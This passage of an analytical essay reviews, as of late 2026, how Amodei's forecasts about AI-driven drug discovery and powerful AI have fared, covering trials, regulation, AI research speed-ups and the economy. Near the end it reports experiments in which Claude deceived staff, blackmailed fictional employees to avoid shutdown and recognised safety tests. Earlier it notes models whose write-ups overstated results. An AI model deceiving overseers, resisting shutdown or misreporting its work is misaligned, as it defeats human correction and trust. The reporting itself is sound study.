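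The length of trials also determines how often researchers can learn from one set of patients before treating the next. According to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the first phase takes several months, the second up to two years and the third one to four years. Together, the three might take two to seven years. A decade could fit about five full rounds at the fastest pace and only one at the slowest, compared with ten on Amodei's one-year timetable.

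### The trouble with laboratory models

Jack Scannell's work on the productivity of drug research poses a harder problem for Amodei. Scannell coined "Eroom's law" ("Moore" backwards) for the finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he says that the decline stopped around 2010 but hasn't reversed. Halving every nine years for 60 years is roughly a hundredfold fall, which matches the rise in the cost of a new drug that *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reported.

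Biologists' tools improved enormously during this decline. The trade publication Drug Target Review reports that DNA sequencing became ten billion times more efficient. Amodei counts sequencing among the major discoveries that he says drive most medical progress, so this history raises doubts about his claim. Scannell gives several reasons for the decline, including that new drugs have to beat cheap old ones that already work well and that regulators have become more cautious.

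Scannell's later work focuses on how well laboratory models, such as mice and cell cultures, predict results in people. He told Lubroth that about 90% of drug projects fail in people, although they presumably worked well in the models beforehand. Feeding AI data from poor models, he said, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

Simple statistics show why the quality of the models matters so much. Suppose researchers score drugs with a laboratory test and pick the top scorer, and both the scores and the drugs' real benefits follow a bell curve. In standard deviations above average, the winner's expected benefit is its score multiplied by the test's correlation with real benefit. The top score is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average among 100 drugs and about 3.9 among 10,000. With a correlation of 0.2, testing 10,000 drugs instead of 100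 raises the expected benefit from 0.50 to 0.77. Testing only 100 drugs with a correlation of 0.3 gives almost as much, 0.75. Scannell's work gives the same rule of thumb, that raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many drugs.

A country of geniuses would therefore achieve much more by building better animal models, cell models and simulations than by proposing more drugs. Amodei hopes that it will build them and that they will reduce the need for repeated trials. Teslo objects that AI needs rich data from people to make accurate predictions, and only trials in people can supply it. Small early trials would help most, because they finish sooner and teach researchers more about the disease.

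Scannell also sees an incentive problem. A company that pays for a better disease model can lose the benefit when rivals see which biological target it has chosen. He thinks AI is very useful, but he calls the wilder forecasts for drug research "preposterous". He compares the situation to early electric factories, whose owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little until they rebuilt the factories over the next 20 or 30 years. Powerful AI could weaken the incentive problem by making better disease models much cheaper to build, but companies and regulators would still have to reorganise their work around those models.

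Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, instead attributes the bottleneck to the difficulty of finding the right biological targets for drugs. This view supports Amodei's argument better, because he expects AI to speed up that sort of research.

### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

AI has already made it easier to find promising molecules. The company Atomwise worked with 482 academic laboratories and screening centres to test its AtomNet system on 318 biological targets. According to the review *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, AtomNet found potent molecules for about 60% of the targets, and chemists made and tested an average of only 85 molecules per target. In early 2026, Drug Target Review described several AI designs that had worked in laboratory tests,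 including a short protein fragment that kills the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

But to become a drug, a molecule that acts on its target must also reach the right part of the body, avoid poisoning the patient and improve the disease. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) separates finding such a molecule from meeting these further requirements, and finds AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". According to the Timmerman Report, Scannell co-wrote the review, so it isn't independent support for his view. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that AI-derived drugs still get stuck in the second phase of trials, as other drugs do.

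By mid-November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs do better than others in the first phase of trials, but that the advantage might not last. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

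One of the more encouraging results came from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result justifies a bigger trial but doesn't show that the drug works.

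Merck and Moderna have gone further with a cancer treatment made separately for each patient. AI chooses which features of the tumour to target, and patients also take an existing drug, Keytruda. The companies announced in 2026 that their final-phase trial had met its goals for keeping patients free of recurrence. Primack and Rychlewski see this as deciding how to treat individual patients rather than wholesale drug development. Even so, it closely fits one of Amodei's forecasts, that AI would make treatments tailored to each tumour's genome affordable on a large scale.

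These trials are weak evidence about powerful AI, because researchers designed most of the drugs years ago with much narrower tools. But they show that faster discovery has not yet produced faster cures. Drug companies' pipelines have doubled, according to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*, while the FDA still approves only several dozen new drugs a year, including 50 in 2024. Formation Bio has a business interest in making this point, since it uses AI to speed up trials.

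### Are the rules changing?

American regulators began trying to speed up early trials in 2026, mainly because of competition from abroad. Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). Ethics review, hospital contracts and patient recruitment cause some of the delay. In June, the agency clarified how much manufacturing data companies need before a first trial, which it estimated could save them 6 to 12 months (*Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026).

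In September, the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme that pairs drug companies with research institutions and reviews parts of an application as they arrive. Applications to join the pilot closed at the end of October, so it is too early for results. Teslo would go further and copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator is just notified. Industry leaders told her that sites there can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast.

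Most of the money and time goes into later trials, which these changes barely affect. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with enrolling patients at hundreds of sites around the world. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau. Saving one year would cut that by about 7%, while Amodei's one-year timetable would cut it by more than 90%.

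## How much of the scenario had come true by the end of 2026?

Amodei's medical forecasts cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so it is too early to judge them. But he has also made several forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and the earliest date he gave was 2026.

### The arrival date

In October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about the risks published in January 2026, he wrote that it could be one to two years away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". These laws describe how models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power.

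Amodei was therefore forecasting roughly the same wait in 2026 as in 2024, and his earliest date had moved from 2026 to about the middle of 2027. That is a small delay for such an uncertain guess. If powerful AI is still one to two years away in 2028, his record will look much worse.

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he was 90% confident that the country of geniuses would exist within ten years. About half of his doubt came from shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. The rest came from tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to three years. Later in the interview he put the ten-year figure at 95% or 99%, so these numbers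 are rough impressions.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at less than 10%. If Amodei's 50% probability were spread evenly over three years, the chance by that date would be about 30%.

As a rough test, Amodei also told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. In February he thought it was very clear that it didn't exist yet.

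### Checking the definition

No AI system in December 2026 clearly had all six properties, though some had parts of them in abundance.

The best evidence for the first property, being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, comes from mathematics. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is a striking example.

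The first property is partly met. Proving unsolved theorems was one of Amodei's own examples of it, but he also required superiority in most other relevant fields, including biology and writing, where the evidence is much thinner.

The same is true of the second, the ability to do anything a person can do remotely, and do it better than the best people. Models have the necessary tools. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months, but he still thought unreliable computer use was one of the things holding back deployment.

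The third property is working alone for hours, days or weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. In January 2026, Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of about four hours.

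That was half a working day at the start of the year. The figure understates what models could do by December, because they have improved quickly since then. But succeeding half the time is too low a standard for an employee, so the third property is partly met.

There is less evidence about the fourth property, operating laboratory equipment and other machines. In the Robin project, for example, people did the laboratory work. AI's ability to run a laboratory by itself remains largely untested.

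The fifth property, millions of fast copies, is probably close to being met. Amodei expected large enough clusters by about 2027. By the earlier rough calculation, a cluster that trains on a trillion tokens a day could run about a million copies. The reading and writing speeds he specified were already achievable in 2024.

The sixth property, that so many copies could work together, is less clear. It has not been tested with anything like a million agents, and success with small teams would not show that it holds, because a few agents dividing up a job need much less coordination than a million would.

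### Can AI do AI research?

The results of two tests from October 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI has good research judgement. For *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

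In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human method they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

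Both results can be right, because choosing a good next experiment is different from having an idea nobody has suggested. Wolf expected AI to be weak at coming up with such ideas. But much of AI research consists of choosing and running experiments, so models could speed it up a lot without any new ideas.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for such a speed-up inside Anthropic by interviewing staff and studying internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. As Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was responsible for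 much of the speed-up.

In February, Amodei had guessed that coding models made Anthropic's work 15 to 20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months before. His guess and METR's estimate measure different things, but together they suggest that AI's contribution grew quickly. By Amdahl's law, to double the pace of a fixed research process, AI would have to cut the time it takes by at least half.

METR also found no shortage of chips or data holding Anthropic back. This is some evidence against the view that AI research will soon run into a physical bottleneck. But a doubling is too small to test Erdil and Barnett's calculation, in which the loop stops short of a tenfold gain. METR believed that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model.

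The estimate comes with several warnings. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR's researchers disagreed about some of it. The acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look bigger.

### Small effects on the economy

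Amodei thinks powerful AI could make economies grow by 10 to 20% a year. No such growth had begun by late 2026. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money for data centres goes on imports, which limits the gain to American GDP. These figures measure the effects of investing in AI rather than of using it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

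One explanation is that AI revenue is growing fast from a tiny base. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. That is about 0.03% of a $30 trillion economy. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion, or about 3%. A company could therefore grow at this rate for years before economists noticed the effect on GDP.

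Amodei was confident about the technology but less sure how fast customers would adopt it. Large companies must put a new tool through legal and security checks, and managers must justify the cost and plan how thousands of people will use it. He guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow the country of geniuses by one or two years, or five at most. He would not risk Anthropic's survival on fast adoption, because the company has to order computing power a year or two in advance. He said that if he bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

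Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that models can't do the job. An AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and the company can copy one that works well. Yet employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year. Patel hires people for simple text tasks because models do them moderately well but don't learn his preferences over six months as a person would. Amodei replied that longer memory within a task and broader training might be enough, and that there was a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two.

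We can't tell from the small economic effects which of them is right, because Amodei's framework predicts a delay while human constraints slow progress, and weak models would cause one too. The order in which fields have advanced is more informative. As the framework predicts, AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, which needs little besides thought, and much less in medicine, which needs patients and time.

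However, mathematics is also easy to check, and developers can more easily train models on tasks with checkable answers. The order could therefore reflect models' abilities rather than outside limits. Novels can help distinguish these explanations, because writing one needs no experiments but judging one is hard. If only outside limits mattered, AI's novels should be improving as fast as its proofs.

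### From a promise to a threat

In 2024, Amodei used the country of geniuses to describe what AI could do for people. In January 2026, he asked readers to consider it as a national security adviser would. They were to imagine fifty million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, able to take ten actions for every one of ours. The country might be hostile, or a terrorist or dictator might use it. Even a peaceful one might cause mass unemployment or change the world too fast. He thought an adviser might well call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

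The figure of 50 million was part of a thought experiment, but it was soon repeated without that context. The headline of the Fortune report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, presents it as a prediction about each future AI cluster, which would match 50 million Nobel laureates in intellect. By June, Amodei had raised the imagined population to 100 million, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He compared a nation with powerful AI fighting one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

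The change of image brings out a serious objection to the 2024 essay, that it assumes away the hardest question, whether the geniuses would share our aims. Amodei replies that he wanted to describe a future worth reaching, and that the risks stand between us and it. This is a fair defence of the essay's purpose, but it leaves a gap in the forecast, because people would have to check the work of geniuses they didn't fully trust, and do so at human speed. If checking took 10% of a project's original time, no amount of intelligence could make the project go more than ten times as fast.

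In January Amodei rejected the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, arguing that models seem to pick up many humanlike motives from their training rather than one fixed goal. But he also described experiments that worried him. In one, Claude deceived Anthropic's staff after researchers gave it training data suggesting the company was evil. In another, when told it would be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also recognise some of its safety tests as tests, which makes its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

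Amodei also did not think AI systems could be relied on to keep one another in check, because companies train them with similar methods, which could fail everywhere at once. The following month he told Douthat that identical settings keep the alignment of millions of agents constant. This is in tension with his earlier concern, because constant alignment is an advantage only if the alignment is good.

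Mowshowitz thought Amodei was still understating the danger. He argued that a country of geniuses could obviously take over if it wanted to, and that it would immediately start improving itself. He therefore saw little point in asking how the world would fare with such a country over several years, since the country would not stay at that level. If he is right, the 2024 essay's timetable has the same problem, because it also spans several years.

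### The call to slow down

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for "a slight moderation". Democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying chips to autocracies, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

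Anthropic had moved some way from this by June. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wanted a mechanism that would let AI companies and governments slow or pause development together. Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, and he thought safety work needed time to catch up.

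He blamed the faster pace mainly on recursive self-improvement. In the 2024 essay he had expected this to matter less than people imagine, but now he warned that it could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and treated it as a reason to slow the whole industry. Both statements can be true, because the first was mostly about how quickly science would advance and the second was about safety.

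He was asking for a substantial slowdown. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In June he had thought powerful AI was probably a year or two away, so such a delay would roughly double the time left. This is consistent with his January argument, which was about whether anyone could make countries slow down, because a slowdown can be necessary even if it is very hard to enforce.

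His own predictions imply that a delay of a year or two would also mean some patients die before a cure arrives. In the September essay, he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentioned that his father had died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

METR published its findings about Anthropic's faster progress less than eight weeks after Amodei's call, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR was comparing the past year with earlier ones, and most of that year came before September, so the findings don't show that he ignored his own advice. METR also criticized Anthropic's public risk report from August. According to Chan and Huamani, it found that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This criticism is more troubling, because companies and governments can hardly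 agree to slow down together if they don't know how fast each company is progressing.
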